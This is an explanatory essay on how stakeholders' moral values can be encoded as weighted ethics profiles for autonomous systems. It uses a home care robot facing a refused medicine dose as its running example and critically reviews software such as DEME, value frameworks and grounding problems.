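# Encoding stakeholders' ethical values as weighted profiles for autonomous systems

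## What an ethics profile is, and the example used throughout

An ethics profile is a machine-readable record of what a person or group cares about morally. An autonomous system, such as a care robot or a drone, uses it to choose between possible actions. The profile lists a few moral considerations, gives each a numerical weight for its importance, and may add rules that the weights cannot override.

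A *stakeholder* is a person or group whom the system's choices affect, or who answers for those choices, and whose values the profile is meant to represent. An *option* is an action the system can take in a given situation. A *dimension* is one named moral consideration, such as safety or privacy, and every option gets a *score* on it from 0 (worst) to 1 (best). A rule or model has to produce that score from facts about the option, such as how late a dose will be or who will hear about it. Researchers call this step the *grounding*. A *weight* is the number that multiplies a dimension's score. The weights in a profile add up to 1, so a stakeholder who wants more weight on safety has to put less on other dimensions.

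Scores and weights are easy to confuse because both are numbers between 0 and 1 attached to words like "safety". A score describes an option and changes with the situation, while a weight describes a stakeholder and, in most designs, stays fixed for at least a whole class of situations. An *ethics profile* consists of one stakeholder's or group's dimensions and weights, along with any *priority rules* (which settle one consideration before another comes into play) and *vetoes* (which remove an option). A clinic might insist that its robot never leave an unconscious patient without help, however highly the patient values being left alone. The clinic can guarantee this in every case with a veto, but not with a weight below 1.

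### Why anyone would want one

One argument for profiles is that they can apply to cases for which nobody wrote a rule. *Robot Be Good* (Anderson and Anderson, 2010) argues that it would be extremely difficult, perhaps impossible, to anticipate every decision a robot might face and program the right response to each. It also rejects barring robots from any action that might raise an ethical concern, because that would rule out work that could greatly improve people's lives. *Why Machine Ethics?* (Allen, Wallach and Smit, 2006) had already argued that hundreds of engineers contribute to one machine and different companies build its parts, so there may be nobody who fully understands how the whole will respond to new inputs. Because a profile records what matters and how much, it can guide decisions in unforeseen cases, but only if the system can score the options in those cases, which is a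 demanding requirement.

The case for giving each stakeholder a separate profile rests on disagreement, since foresight alone would justify giving every robot the same general principles. *Engineering Digital Systems for Humanity* (2024), a research roadmap for software engineers, cites the Moral Machine experiment as evidence that demographic and cultural traits affect moral preferences. In that experiment, people around the world judged what a self-driving car should do in an unavoidable crash. People seem to disagree more about how to rank values than about which values to include. *Ethics and autonomous agents* (Boissier, Bonnet and colleagues, 2017) reviews work in psychology and reports the idea that human values are almost universal and finite in number, while their relative importance varies and depends heavily on context. If that is roughly right, a designer can hope to offer everyone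 the same dimensions and let the weights differ. Allen and his co-authors had already asked, in passing, whether a robot should rush to help a stranger when that delays its owner's errand, and whether the owner should be able to set this.

Autili, Memon and colleagues (2026) extend this point in *The Runtime Dimension of Ethics in Self-Adaptive Systems* with the example of a drone that monitors the environment. Its flight path affects the accuracy of the data, the battery, the wildlife below and the privacy of people living nearby. Aviation law partly settles which path to take, but the rest is a trade-off on which reasonable people differ, and the acceptable amount of disturbance to animals may change with the season or local feeling. They conclude that designers should specify how a system acquires and revises ethical preferences while it runs, rather than try to fix them in advance. They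 set out a research agenda and test no system, so they argue that profiles are needed but do not show that they work.

Autili and colleagues borrow the philosopher Luciano Floridi's distinction between *hard ethics*, the demands of law, regulation and safety, and *soft ethics*, the choices that remain open once a system has met those demands. On this view, a stakeholder's weights apply only to soft ethics, so a drone owner who gives no weight to privacy must still obey privacy law.

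### Where the idea comes from

The idea that there are several moral considerations, none of which always overrides the others, comes mostly from the Oxford philosopher W. D. Ross. *What Makes Right Acts Right?* (Ross, 1930) describes a number of *prima facie duties*, whereas utilitarians recognised only a duty to produce the most good. A prima facie duty counts for or against an act, but another duty can outweigh it. If I have promised to meet a friend for some trivial purpose and could prevent a serious accident by breaking the promise, I should break it, although the promise still counts as a reason to go. Ross listed duties of fidelity (keeping promises), reparation, gratitude, justice, beneficence, self-improvement and not injuring others. He offered the list "without claiming completeness or finality", so the number of dimensions was open to argument from the start. The Stanford Encyclopedia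 of Philosophy's entry, *William David Ross* (2010), lists only five basic duties, leaving out justice and self-improvement.

Ross also thought that some duties generally weigh more than others. He held that the duty not to harm people is more binding than the duty to do them good, so only a substantial benefit can justify a harm. But he gave the duties no numerical weights, and he thought that how pressing a duty is depends on the circumstances. He also denied that any principle leads from the separate duties to a verdict on the whole act. He compared judging an act to judging a poem, which is beautiful in some respects and not in others, and whose overall beauty nobody works out by logic. Giving each duty a fixed weight therefore goes beyond Ross's theory, and he had reasons for not doing so.

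The numbers come from a different field, management science, where researchers in the 1970s developed methods for choices with conflicting objectives, such as where to build an airport or which nuclear plant to close. The standard work is *Decisions with Multiple Objectives*, which Ralph Keeney and Howard Raiffa published in 1976. In *Multiple Criteria Decision Making, Multiattribute Utility Theory* (2008), Wallenius, Dyer and colleagues put the book's approach first among the methods for choosing from a limited set of alternatives. In outline, the analyst evaluates each alternative on two or more attributes and tries to capture the decision maker's preferences in a mathematical function of those attributes.

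Keeney and Raiffa's preface modestly calls the method prescriptive, an aid for "normally intelligent people who want to think hard and systematically" about real problems. The numbers help decision makers clarify their own thinking, and if the result looks wrong to them, they can go back and find which number was wrong. An ethics profile uses much of the same arithmetic, but nobody checks the result before the robot acts on it, so errors in the numbers are much more serious than they were in 1976.

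The field of *machine ethics*, which aims to build ethical decision-making into machines themselves, applied Ross's duties to computers. The Andersons trace the term to J. Storrs Hall in 2000. Their project page, Machine Ethics, lists two programs, Jeremy (2004) and MedEthEx (2006). In 2010 they presented Nao, a small humanoid robot that reminded patients to take their medicine. They described it as the first robot whose behaviour followed an ethical principle, which their software had derived from example cases.

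The Andersons used one principle for all patients. They took their examples from cases where people could agree on the right answer, and they thought machines should not make autonomous decisions where ethicists disagree. Researchers who now work on profiles instead treat disagreement between reasonable people as normal and try to give the machine a usable description of it. I don't think the Andersons' position is obsolete. Someone who accepts it can still use weights, but only in areas where stakeholders' weights hardly differ.

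One of the two current terms for such a description is *value system*. Holgado-Sánchez, Vamplew and colleagues (2026), in *Learning the Value Systems of Societies with Preference-based Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning*, represent a person's value system as a set of weights, one for each value, that lie between 0 and 1 and add up to 1. They keep the weights separate from the grounding, which defines what each value means in practice. They assume that people in one society nearly agree on the grounding, as they think is the case in medicine, but differ substantially in the weights. A related paper, *Learning the Value Systems of Agents with Preference-based and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026), notes that other researchers use either weights or a plain ordering of values, and that making values computable may simplify them somewhat.

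*A Self-Negotiation Framework for Ethical Decision-Making during Task Interruptions in Service Robots* (Reichert, Memon and colleagues, 2026) defines the other term, *ethical profile*, as a structured representation of a user's moral preferences in a given context. In its example, a robot in a shopping mall is guiding Alice, who has a small child with her and is in a hurry, to a bathroom. Bob, who is elderly, interrupts to ask the way to a pharmacy. Each of them has ranked six statements of the form "give precedence to ..." from 1 to 5. Alice gives 4 to people with a small child, 3 to people in urgency and 2 to the elderly; Bob gives them 5, 3 and 4. The robot adds up the ranks of the conditions that apply to each person. Alice's request totals 7 and Bob's 2 by her ranks, and 8 and 4 by his. Both profiles favour Alice, so the robot continues guiding her.

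Ranks of this kind constrain a user less than weights do. A user can rank everything a 5 without prioritizing anything, but when weights must add up to 1, raising one means lowering another. Reichert and colleagues have so far tried their system only in simulation.

### A patient refuses a medicine

The running example adapts the Andersons' reminder robot. In their version, a doctor tells the robot when the medicine is due, how much harm missing it could cause, how much good the medicine should do, and how long the harm or loss of benefit would take to set in. The robot then tracks three duties: securing the benefit of the medicine, preventing harm, and respecting the autonomy of a competent adult patient. It notifies the overseer only when the patient could come to harm or lose considerable benefit.

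Here the patient lives at home and has just refused a dose. The example merges two of the three duties, those concerning benefit and harm, into one dimension, safety. It keeps the third, autonomy, and adds privacy, because a robot in someone's home sees a great deal and passes some of it on when it messages a nurse. Anderson and Anderson, in *Machine Ethics*, discuss a care system that watches the woman it looks after, and remark that it gives the distinct impression of violating her privacy.

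The robot has three options, with these scores:

| Option | Safety | Autonomy | Privacy |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: respect the refusal and tell no one | 0.2 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| B: notify the nurse at once | 1.0 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| C: wait an hour and then notify | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Three stakeholders have a claim to be heard: the patient, the clinic that prescribed the medicine and answers for the treatment, and the patient's daughter. Their weights are:

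| Stakeholder | Safety | Autonomy | Privacy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patient | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.30 |
| Clinic | 0.70 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| Daughter | 0.55 | 0.25 | 0.20 |

All of these numbers are inventions for the sake of illustration. They come from no patient, clinic or experiment.

The first table is the same for all three stakeholders, and only the second varies from person to person. This reflects the assumption of Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues, which can be challenged even in this example. The daughter might object that option C should not get a better privacy score than option B, since the nurse learns the same fact an hour later. The patient might reply that the hour matters because it leaves time to take the medicine or call the nurse themselves. This disagreement is about the grounding, so changing the weights would not settle it.

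The weights raise harder questions. The clinic's 0.70 for safety could mean that safety is important in general, or that the clinic would give up a specific amount of autonomy for a specific amount of safety on these particular scales. Someone also has to obtain the patient's 0.50 for autonomy, and the patient might give a different figure next week or after a bad night. The machine may or may not behave differently if that 0.50 becomes 0.25. A critic could also accept every figure in both tables as an honest report and still doubt that one scale can measure both a nurse's timely visit and a kept secret.

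## Inside a profile file: from facts to a chosen option

DEME (Democratically Governed Ethics Module Engine) is working software that handles every step from facts to a chosen option. Andrew Bond of San José State University wrote it as the ethics layer of ErisML, an open-source Python library for governing AI agents in homes, hospitals, factories and similar places. He documents it on the *ErisML* page of PyPI, the public catalogue from which programmers install Python packages. DEME is designed so that any stakeholder can add a small program, called a *module*, that represents their ethical outlook.

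### The record of ethical facts

A care robot's raw data are dose times, diagnosis codes and sensor readings. DEME's modules never see these. A separate program converts them into a record that Bond calls EthicalFacts, one for each option. The record has nine groups of fields:

- the risk of harm and the possible benefit
- the rights and duties at stake
- fairness and the risk of discrimination
- consent, and whether the option preserves autonomy
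- the effect on privacy and the sensitivity of the data
- the scale of the social effects and the effect on the environment
- relationships of care and the virtues involved
- who has authority to decide, and whether stakeholders had a say
- how confident the assessment is, and what remains unknown

This separation lets the same module work in a hospital or a warehouse, and it lets a reviewer read exactly what the module received. *ApplE* (2025), a formal vocabulary for applied ethics, also represents the parts of an ethical decision instead of attaching a single moral label to it.

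Some of these "facts" already contain moral judgements. The risk of harm is an ordinary estimate, but a fairness score depends partly on a moral judgement, and so does the yes/no field for whether an option preserves autonomy. In the running example, option C (wait an hour and then notify the nurse) scores 0.5 on autonomy. A yes/no field cannot hold 0.5, so whoever writes the conversion has to decide whether a delayed message respects the patient's refusal. That decision is the grounding, and DEME completes it before any ethics module runs.

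The conversion can also fail. One of the library's tests checks that the program skips an option whose facts it cannot build. Skipping the option keeps the robot running, but a missing reading could remove option A from the choice even though no one judged it wrong.

### Modules and their verdicts

A module reads one option's record and returns a score, a verdict and its reasons. Bond's sample module, written for a "safety officer", considers only harm. It subtracts the expected harm from 1 and turns the result into one of five verdicts:

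| Score | Verdict |
|---|---|
| 0.8 to 1.0 | strongly prefer |
| 0.6 to just under 0.8 | prefer |
| 0.4 to just under 0.6 | neutral |
| 0.2 to just under 0.4 | avoid |
| under 0.2 | forbid |

In this table, the running example's safety scores correspond to "strongly prefer" for telling the nurse at once (1.0), "neutral" for waiting an hour (0.5) and "avoid" for telling no one (0.2).

A single score per option hides a lot of information, so DEME 2.0 replaced it with a list of nine numbers called the *moral vector*. Eight represent moral dimensions, and the ninth, epistemic quality, measures how certain the assessment is.

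| Dimension | 0 means | 1 means |
|---|---|---|
| Physical harm | none | catastrophic |
| Respect for rights | violated | fully respected |
| Fairness and equity | discriminatory | fair |
| Respect for autonomy | coerced | autonomous |
| Protection of privacy | violated | protected |
| Society and environment | harmful | beneficial |
| Virtue and care | callous | caring |
| Legitimacy and trust | illegitimate | legitimate |
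| Epistemic quality | uncertain | certain |

Bond also sorts the modules into five tiers:

- **Tier 0, constitutional:** a profile cannot remove these modules, and they can veto an option. The example is a "Geneva" module, a baseline that Bond compares to the Geneva Conventions.
- **Tier 1, core safety:** these modules guard against physical harm and can also veto.
- **Tier 2, rights and fairness:** these cover autonomy, consent and fair treatment.
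- **Tier 3, soft values:** these cover doing good and acting virtuously, and they only advise.
- **Tier 4, meta-governance:** these watch the system itself, for instance for drift in its behaviour.

The tiers are themselves a moral position. Modules that prevent harm can veto options, while modules that promote good can only advise, which is close to Ross's view that the duty not to harm is more binding than the duty to do good. In Bond's description, core safety has an explicit veto, but the tier that holds autonomy and consent does not. A patient who puts half of the weight in their profile on autonomy may therefore start at a disadvantage that the weights do not show.

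### From several judgements to one option

The governance step combines the modules' judgements according to the profile. A profile can contain vetoes, stakeholder weights, priority levels and a rule for ties, such as preferring the option that keeps things as they are. The software filters out forbidden options, adds up the weighted scores and applies a minimum threshold. DEME 2.0 also divides the work by speed: a "reflex" layer checks vetoes in under 100 microseconds, a "tactical" layer does the full assessment in 10 to 100 milliseconds, and a "strategic" layer adjusts policy over seconds or hours.

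In Bond's main demonstration, a hospital must decide whom to treat. A questionnaire built around short stories first produces a profile, such as one named Jain-1. The options are to treat patient A, who has critical chest pain and is the most disadvantaged, to treat patient B, who is moderately ill but more stable, or to make a discriminatory allocation to patient C. Three modules judge each option, and in the published sample record the system selects patient A. The demonstration shows that the parts work together, but it hardly tests the weights, because almost any sensible weights would select A. Patient A has a stronger claim than B on both urgency and disadvantage, and the allocation to C violates rights.

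Combining judgements is debatable, and Bond's own later project avoids it. PyPI's *ErisML Compiler* page describes a program, still in "alpha" in 2026, that turns a written account of a situation into a graph of people, acts and commitments. It then evaluates the graph from the standpoints of consequences, Kantian duty, virtue and care. If the verdicts conflict, it reports all of them and leaves the choice to the caller, because Bond regards that choice as a philosophical commitment that software should not make silently. This policy is reasonable when a person is waiting for the output, but a robot alone with a patient at night has to act in the meantime, so it needs a rule like DEME's.

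After the choice, DEME writes an audit record. The records carry hashes, which are short fingerprints computed from their contents, and the software links them in a chain so that later tampering can be detected. The chain cannot reveal that an estimate of harm was already wrong when somebody entered it.

### A profile for the clinic

The file below is an illustration made up for the running example. It does not follow DEME's own schema.

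```
name:           clinic_refused_dose, version 1
stakeholder:    the clinic
applies_to:     refused or missed doses, patient at home
scale:          0 = worst, 1 = best, on every dimension
grounding:      dose_rules, version 1
weights:        safety 0.70, autonomy 0.20, privacy 0.10
veto:           if the patient is unconscious, remove every
                option that does not call for help
priority:       legal duties before weights
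minimum_total:  0.40, otherwise call the nurse
tie_break:      follow the existing care plan
low_confidence: below 0.60, ask a person
audit:          keep facts, scores, vetoes and choice
```

The *name* and *version* let an investigator check later which profile was in force. *Stakeholder* identifies whose values these are, and *applies_to* limits them to one class of situations. For example, if a clinic gives safety a weight of 0.70 for cases where a patient refuses a dose, that weight does not apply to decisions about cameras in the bathroom.

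*Scale* sets the direction of every score. *Grounding* identifies the rules that produce the scores. It needs its own version number because the same safety score of 0.70 means something different after a clinic rewrites its rules for scoring safety. The *weights* are those of the running example. The *veto* and the *priority* rule override the weights, as a later section explains.

The next three fields cover difficult cases. If no option reaches the *minimum_total*, the robot calls the nurse instead of choosing the option with the highest total. The *tie_break* field decides between options with equal totals, and *low_confidence* sends doubtful cases to a person. *Audit* lists the records the robot must keep. With the scores given earlier, telling the nurse at once totals 0.76, waiting an hour 0.50 and telling no one 0.44, so the robot tells the nurse at once.

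If the clinic left the weights blank in DEME itself, it could use the library's default weights. Bond derived these from about 20,000 letters to the American advice column *Dear Abby*, dated 1985 to 2017, with separate weights for family, workplace and friendship. He does not name the collection on the project page, but its size and dates match the collection used in The Pudding's *30 Years of American Anxieties* (2018). The letters are about husbands, children, friends and bosses. Probably about two-thirds of the writers were women, and the columnists chose which letters to print.

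Such a source is useful because it contains real moral problems that people cared enough about to write down. But none of Bond's three contexts is medical care, and problems sent to a columnist are a poor guide to how a clinic should trade a patient's health against their privacy. The compiler project has since added named profiles that Bond fitted to a published dataset, one for *Dear Abby* and one for the Reddit forum "Am I the Asshole". Users can now at least see which community the weights come from and switch to another.

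### Where the numbers can go wrong

In DEME's moral vector, a high number is good on every dimension except physical harm, where it is bad. If someone copies the clinic's 0.70 weight for safety onto physical harm without reversing the scale, telling no one, with a harm of 0.8, totals 0.86, while telling the nurse at once totals 0.06. The robot would then stay silent because of the clinic's high weight on safety. Waiting an hour totals 0.50 either way, so a tester who tried only that option would miss the error. Bond's sample module reverses the scale correctly, so the danger is in the modules and weights that other people write.

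A subtler problem is that epistemic quality is in the same vector as the moral dimensions, so a profile can give it a weight as if certainty were good in itself. For example, if a profile gives safety a weight of 0.8 and certainty a weight of 0.2, an option with a safety score of 0.2 and a certainty of 1.0 totals 0.36. An option with an expected safety score of 0.3 and a certainty of 0.4 totals 0.32. The first option ranks higher even though its expected safety is lower.

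Caution about poorly understood options is often sensible, but it belongs in how the other scores are handled. For this, DEME's third version has tools that represent an uncertain score by many random samples, from which a designer can compute, for example, the average of the worst 5 percent.

Cut-offs are the third trap, and the sample module contains an example. Telling no one has an expected harm of 0.8, so its safety score should be exactly 0.2, which gives "avoid". But Python stores 0.8 as a binary fraction slightly above 0.8, so 1.0 minus 0.8 comes out slightly below 0.2. Bond's code therefore returns "forbid", though the attached explanation still gives the score as 0.20. If "forbid" counts as a veto, a rounding error in the seventeenth decimal place rules out the patient's preferred option.

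Rounding the score would fix that case, but a true 0.19 and a true 0.21 would still get very different treatment, although nobody can estimate harm that precisely. The cut-offs also differ between parts of the project. In an example on the compiler's PyPI page, a harm of 0.76 to one party leads to "forbid", whereas the sample module would return "avoid".

### Testing whether the wording changes the choice

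Bond accepts that no experiment can establish whether an ethical theory is true, but argues that engineers can still test whether a system is consistent. Under his Bond Invariance Principle, a system's verdict must not change unless the ethical situation does. The tests reorder or relabel the options, convert the units or reword the evidence. If the verdict changes, the system has failed, and the test produces a small counterexample for the programmer to study.

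Some changes should be able to alter the verdict. Removing the discrimination from the allocation to patient C changes the facts, and loading another stakeholder's profile changes the values, so the audit record lists neither change as a pass or a failure. The reminder robot's choice may well depend on whose profile is loaded, but it should not depend on whether a programmer labels option A "tell no one" or "keep the patient's confidence".

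To measure consistency, Bond defines an index as −log(1 − *v*), where *v* is the share of tests in which the choice changes by more than a small threshold. Zero means perfect consistency. He calibrated the index on 100 scenarios and 18 transformations, each at five strengths. Nine of the transformations alter surface features such as order and capital letters. The other nine add the vocabulary of one ethical dimension, for instance by describing an option in terms of rights. He ran them on five evaluators, which are simple decision programs that he wrote for the purpose:

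| What Bond built the evaluator to do | Expected index | Measured index |
|---|---|---|
| Ignore all differences of presentation | 0.00–0.05 | 0.0000 |
| Ignore nearly all of them | 0.00–0.05 | 0.0006 |
| Favour the first option and penalise the last | 0.10–0.35 | 0.3383 |
| React to label length, capitals and wording | 0.20–0.50 | 0.2007 |
| Choose at random | 0.55–1.00 | 0.6082 |

All five results fall within the expected ranges, two of them only just, so the index can tell a program with a strong built-in bias from one without it. This tests the index itself and doesn't show how consistent a real system would be.

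The perfect score also needs careful interpretation, because the first evaluator gets it by simplifying the labels before it decides. It deletes prefixes and anything in brackets, standardizes capitalization and replaces known synonyms. The tests vary the labels in largely these ways. The same code would shorten "notify the nurse (patient objects)" to "notify the nurse". This does no harm if the objection is already in the facts record, but otherwise the evaluator achieves consistency by discarding relevant information.

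Bond reports 10,500 tests for each evaluator, but eighteen transformations at five strengths on 100 scenarios make only 9,000. If his logarithm is the natural one, the random evaluator's inconsistency score of 0.6082 means that it changed its choice in about 46 percent of tests, although two independent random picks from two or more options should differ at least half the time. Bond rates this score "High" in his calibration table but only "Moderate" on his separate scale for deciding whether to deploy a system, where the advice is to fix the system first. "Do not deploy" begins at a score of 1, which on the same assumption means changed choices in about 63 percent of tests, and a hospital should want a much stricter limit.

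Even a strict limit would ensure only consistency, because a program that always picked the most harmful option, no matter how anyone described that option, would have a perfect index of zero.

The PyPI page gives instructions for running the tests on Llama language models, but no results. There appears to be no published field trial of DEME and no assessment by anyone outside the project. Bond's paper on the consistency framework was still under review when he last updated the documentation, in December 2025. His licence allows non-commercial research and teaching, but a clinic that wanted DEME to run its reminder robot autonomously would need his written permission, because the licence lists healthcare among the high-risk uses it does not cover by default.

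## Choosing the dimensions: value frameworks and what their labels measure

DEME comes with its own list of dimensions, but a designer can also borrow one. A *value framework* is a named, published list of values or principles. Five of them recur in work on profiles:

| Framework | Dimensions | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Schwartz's basic values | 10 broad values, or 19 narrower ones | Describe what motivates people |
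| Moral foundations theory | Care, fairness, loyalty, authority, sanctity and, in later versions, liberty | Describe people's moral intuitions |
| Four principles of biomedical ethics | Autonomy, beneficence, non-maleficence, justice | Guide clinical decisions |
| Ross's duties | The seven duties described earlier | Say what makes an act right |
| Human rights | Civil and political; economic, social and cultural; solidarity rights | Say what people are entitled to |

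The psychologist Shalom Schwartz developed his list of values from an older survey by Milton Rokeach, in which people ranked 18 ultimate goals and 18 ways of behaving (*Constructing Schwartz values framework using the Rokeach values survey*). He arranged the values in a circle. Neighbouring values, such as benevolence and universalism (concern for all people and for nature), have similar motives, so one act tends to serve both. Universalism and power lie on opposite sides, and an act that serves one tends to hinder the other. Because the circle is continuous, a researcher can divide it into as many values as a study needs (*Comparing results of an exact vs. an approximate (Bayesian) measurement invariance test*). The classic version has 10 values and the refined version has 19.

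Researchers have validated the theory in more than 80 countries, although *The Theory of Individual Values in the Chinese Population* notes inconsistent results in Chinese samples. *Cross-Cultural Differences and Similarities in Human Value Instantiation* (Hanel, Maio and colleagues, 2018) reports that nationality explains on average only 2 to 12 percent of the differences in people's priorities, so a default profile for "British patients" would fit many of them badly.

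Moral foundations theory traces morality to several evolved concerns that each culture develops in its own way. A recent revision splits fairness into equality and proportionality (people get what they have earned), because the original label covered both.

The four principles come from Tom Beauchamp and James Childress, who popularized them in 1979. *PrinciplismQA* (2025) summarizes them as respecting a patient's informed decisions, avoiding unnecessary harm, acting in the patient's best interest and distributing care fairly. Beauchamp and Childress deliberately did not rank them, so each user has to supply the weights. Page (2012), in *The four principles*, found that researchers can measure an individual's weights.

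Lists of rights often follow the jurist Karel Vasak, who in 1977 sorted human rights into three "generations". The first includes the rights to vote and to a fair trial, the second the rights to health and education, and the third the rights to peace and a healthy environment.

### Describing values and prescribing them

The first two frameworks in the table describe what people care about, and the other three prescribe how people ought to act. *VALUEFLOW* (Kim, Hyeon and colleagues, 2026) makes nearly the same distinction, separating Schwartz's values and the moral foundations from duties and rights. A profile can use either kind of framework, but neither substitutes well for the other.

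Schwartz's list includes power, achievement and hedonism. If the daughter in the running example scores high on power, the score describes her motives but gives the robot no moral reason to help her control her parent. Schwartz's surveys also have respondents rate how important each value is as a guiding principle in their own lives. A person can live by tradition and still not want a machine to impose it on others. A designer who copies such answers into a profile therefore turns a description of someone's motives into instructions for treating other people, and the framework provides no way to identify motives that the robot should not serve.

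The opposite mistake loses information about the person. If the patient refused the dose because of a religious fast, a profile based on the four principles would record only an exercise of autonomy. One based on Schwartz's list would record tradition, and one based on moral foundations theory might record sanctity. From either of those labels, the robot could guess that the patient will take the medicine after sunset.

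The list of rights that Kim and colleagues use includes freedom from torture. International law allows no exceptions to this right, so it needs a veto rather than a weight.

### Presets named after whole theories

A settings menu could instead offer complete theories, such as "utilitarian" or "duty-based". Aijaz, Goel and colleagues (2026) come close to this in *Beyond Binary Moral Judgment*. They placed written moral dilemmas in a triangle whose corners are consequentialism (which judges acts by their outcomes), deontology (by duties) and virtue ethics (by character). They gave each dilemma three shares that add up to 1, as weights do. They then trained a classifier to pick which of 15 more specific theories, five for each corner, best fits a dilemma.

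The classifier was right 88.9 percent of the time with the shares and the figures derived from them, and 85.6 percent of the time without them. All the accuracies that Aijaz and colleagues report would fit a test set of 90 cases, so the shares may have helped with only three of them. A language model, DeepSeek V3, produced the shares, and the researchers also used DeepSeek to write some of the 450 cases.

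These shares describe which theory best explains a decision. Aijaz and colleagues do not use them to choose between options, and doing so would be difficult. Their consequentialist corner includes both act utilitarianism, which counts everyone's good, and ethical egoism, which counts only the decision maker's own. A preset of "100 percent consequentialist" therefore does not specify whose good the robot should promote.

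Mixing theories is even harder. Suppose a preset is 60 percent utilitarian and 40 percent duty-based, and the utilitarian part uses the safety scores, which are 1.0 for telling the nurse at once and 0.2 for telling no one. The duty-based part forbids breaking a confidence without consent, so it scores telling the nurse 0 and telling no one 1. Telling the nurse wins by 0.60 to 0.52. The preset chooses an option that the duty-based theory forbids, because it treats the prohibition as a preference with a weight of 0.4.

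A designer can imitate a single yes-or-no prohibition by giving it more than half the total weight, because no gain elsewhere can then outweigh breaking it. If every option breaks the prohibition, however, the system will still choose the one with the highest weighted sum, even though the theory may permit none of them.

The imitation also fails for a theory that ranks graded considerations. If a theory puts autonomy strictly before safety, an option that scores 0.50 on autonomy and 0 on safety beats one that scores 0.49 on autonomy and 1 on safety. A weighted sum gives the same result only if autonomy has a weight above 0.99, and a smaller gap in autonomy would require an even higher weight. Only a weight of 1 works for every gap, but it prevents safety from breaking ties, which the theory allows. Such a theory needs a priority rule because no set of weights reproduces it.

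### Twenty-two dimensions from several theories

Chaudhari (2026), in *ERTS*, uses ethical theories as a source of dimensions rather than as settings. In the resulting Ethical Consequence Space, each option gets a score from 0 to 1 on up to 22 considerations, such as harm to others, discrimination, transparency, violation of consent and reversibility. Chaudhari presents the space as grounded in utilitarian, deontological and virtue ethics, but there is no theory of virtue among the sources listed in the table, which are Mill, Rawls, Kant, the capabilities approach of Amartya Sen and Martha Nussbaum, Beauchamp's work on autonomy, and Ross.

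Chaudhari settled on 22 dimensions by trial and error. With 15, fairness and discrimination merged into one factor, which hid some biased decisions. With 25, three dimensions (cultural sensitivity, environmental impact and harm to future generations) hardly varied across the test scenarios, so Chaudhari removed them. That is reasonable for tests about hospitals, hiring and loans, but reusing the list for the environmental drone described earlier, whose flight path disturbs wildlife, would be a serious mistake.

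Chaudhari built the space to test whether a system's choices hold steady under manipulation. Seventeen functions alter the numbers in ways meant to resemble corporate spin, government pressure, censorship and the like. Each function changes a dimension's value *x* as follows:

*x*′ = *x* + *δm* + noise, cut off at 0 and 1

Here *δ* is the direction and size of the change for that dimension, and *m* is the strength of the attack. Six kinds of constraint keep the changes plausible. For example, no dimension may change by more than 0.5, the changes may not total more than 2.0, and harm and welfare may not both rise.

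Four simple decision programs and two older language models each faced 250 altered cases based on 50 two-option dilemmas. Gemini 2.0 Flash never failed. Llama 3.2, a small model with a billion parameters, failed 55 times. It did worst on attacks that targeted fairness, resisting only 60 percent of them. Only Gemini and a rule-based program passed Chaudhari's overall assessment.

A system can be right to change its choice, though, because these functions change the recorded consequences, while Bond's tests in the previous section mostly reword a case without changing its facts. If an option became much more discriminatory, a good system might have to switch to the other one. A system that ignored the numbers altogether would have a perfect record because it would never change its choice, and Chaudhari concedes that Gemini's reasoning may have been partly independent of the numbers.

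The programs' names can also mislead. Chaudhari concludes that training on human preferences may not make a system robust, because the "RLHF" program did worse than the rule-based one. RLHF (reinforcement learning from human feedback) is the usual method for training language models on people's judgements, but this program is a hand-built scoring rule, so the comparison is weak evidence about models trained with RLHF.

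### Grounding: what a label means in practice

Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues give grounding an exact definition. They start with a set of values that are only labels. For each value *v*, the grounding supplies an ordering of possible behaviours from least to most aligned with it, with ties allowed. A function *f*ᵥ represents this ordering if, for any two behaviours *a* and *b*:

*b* is at least as aligned with *v* as *a* exactly when *f*ᵥ(*b*) ≥ *f*ᵥ(*a*)

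Each value has one ordering and one function. A person's weights are used only afterwards, to add these functions into that person's total for a behaviour. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues say their framework can be seen as "welfarist utilitarian", because it treats values as different sources of good and adds them up. Changing the labels doesn't alter this, so a machine whose profile is filled with Ross's duties still maximizes a total.

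An ordering shows which behaviour is better but not by how much, and a weighted sum depends on both. In the running example, waiting an hour comes second on all three dimensions, with a score of 0.5 on each. With the daughter's weights it totals 0.50, and telling the nurse at once wins with 0.64. If waiting scored 0.9 on autonomy and privacy instead, it would still come second on every dimension, so the orderings would be unchanged, but its total would be 0.68 and the robot would wait. The daughter and the clinic could therefore agree on every ranking and use the same weights, but still get different behaviour because their scores differ.

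People often disagree about the orderings as well. Suppose a nurse has one free hour and two patients, and both families give fairness a weight of 0.5. One family thinks a fair nurse splits the hour equally, and the other thinks she spends it with the sicker patient. Comparing the weights in their profiles would not reveal this disagreement.

Zhao, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Diseases, Common Dilemmas*, show how much a single label can hide. They gave 11 language models 208 short cases about rare diseases, each with two defensible next steps. The researchers tagged each step with the value it served but did not show the models the tags. When one step was tagged as serving justice, the models chose it 57 to 70 percent of the time, a higher rate than for any other principle.

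Zhao and colleagues then divided justice into four kinds: priority for the greatest need, correcting disadvantage, equal distribution and the greatest overall benefit. The models' choices for justice favoured equal distribution more often than any other kind, including need. A clinic that asked for "justice" and meant priority for the sickest would probably not get what it intended.

Even the short definition of "equality" concerns whether a therapy costing, say, $2 million a year is justifiable when it uses up a disproportionate share of the budget, which many readers would call cost control. A committee also had to decide nearly all the cases involving justice, so the models may partly have been responding to that setting.

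*Do Language Models Share Your Doctor's Priorities?* (Chandak, Alkin and colleagues, 2026) gives some reason to doubt the near-consensus on groundings that Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues assume in medicine. Eight physicians judged whether each option in 50 clinical dilemmas promoted, violated or did not affect each of the four principles. On average, two physicians who judged the same case agreed only 59 percent of the time.

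The physicians seldom took opposite sides, however. In 83 percent of the disagreements, one thought that a principle was at stake and the other thought that it was not. Such disagreements still matter for a profile, because the patient's weight of 0.50 has no effect on the choice if a message to the nurse is grounded as neutral for autonomy, but a large effect if it is grounded as a violation.

Hanel and colleagues asked 630 people, mostly students, in Brazil, India and Britain for typical situations in which a value mattered, and found several differences between the countries in the behaviours people named. In a second study with 677 participants, people could match behaviours from another country to the right value. People in different countries may therefore agree on what the labels mean more than their first examples suggest.

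But people recognize that an act bears on a value more easily than they agree on how the value applies. Hanel and colleagues also cite research on Turkey, where people valued equality as much as other Europeans did but supported gender equality less. Valuing equality and supporting gender equality had a slightly negative correlation there.
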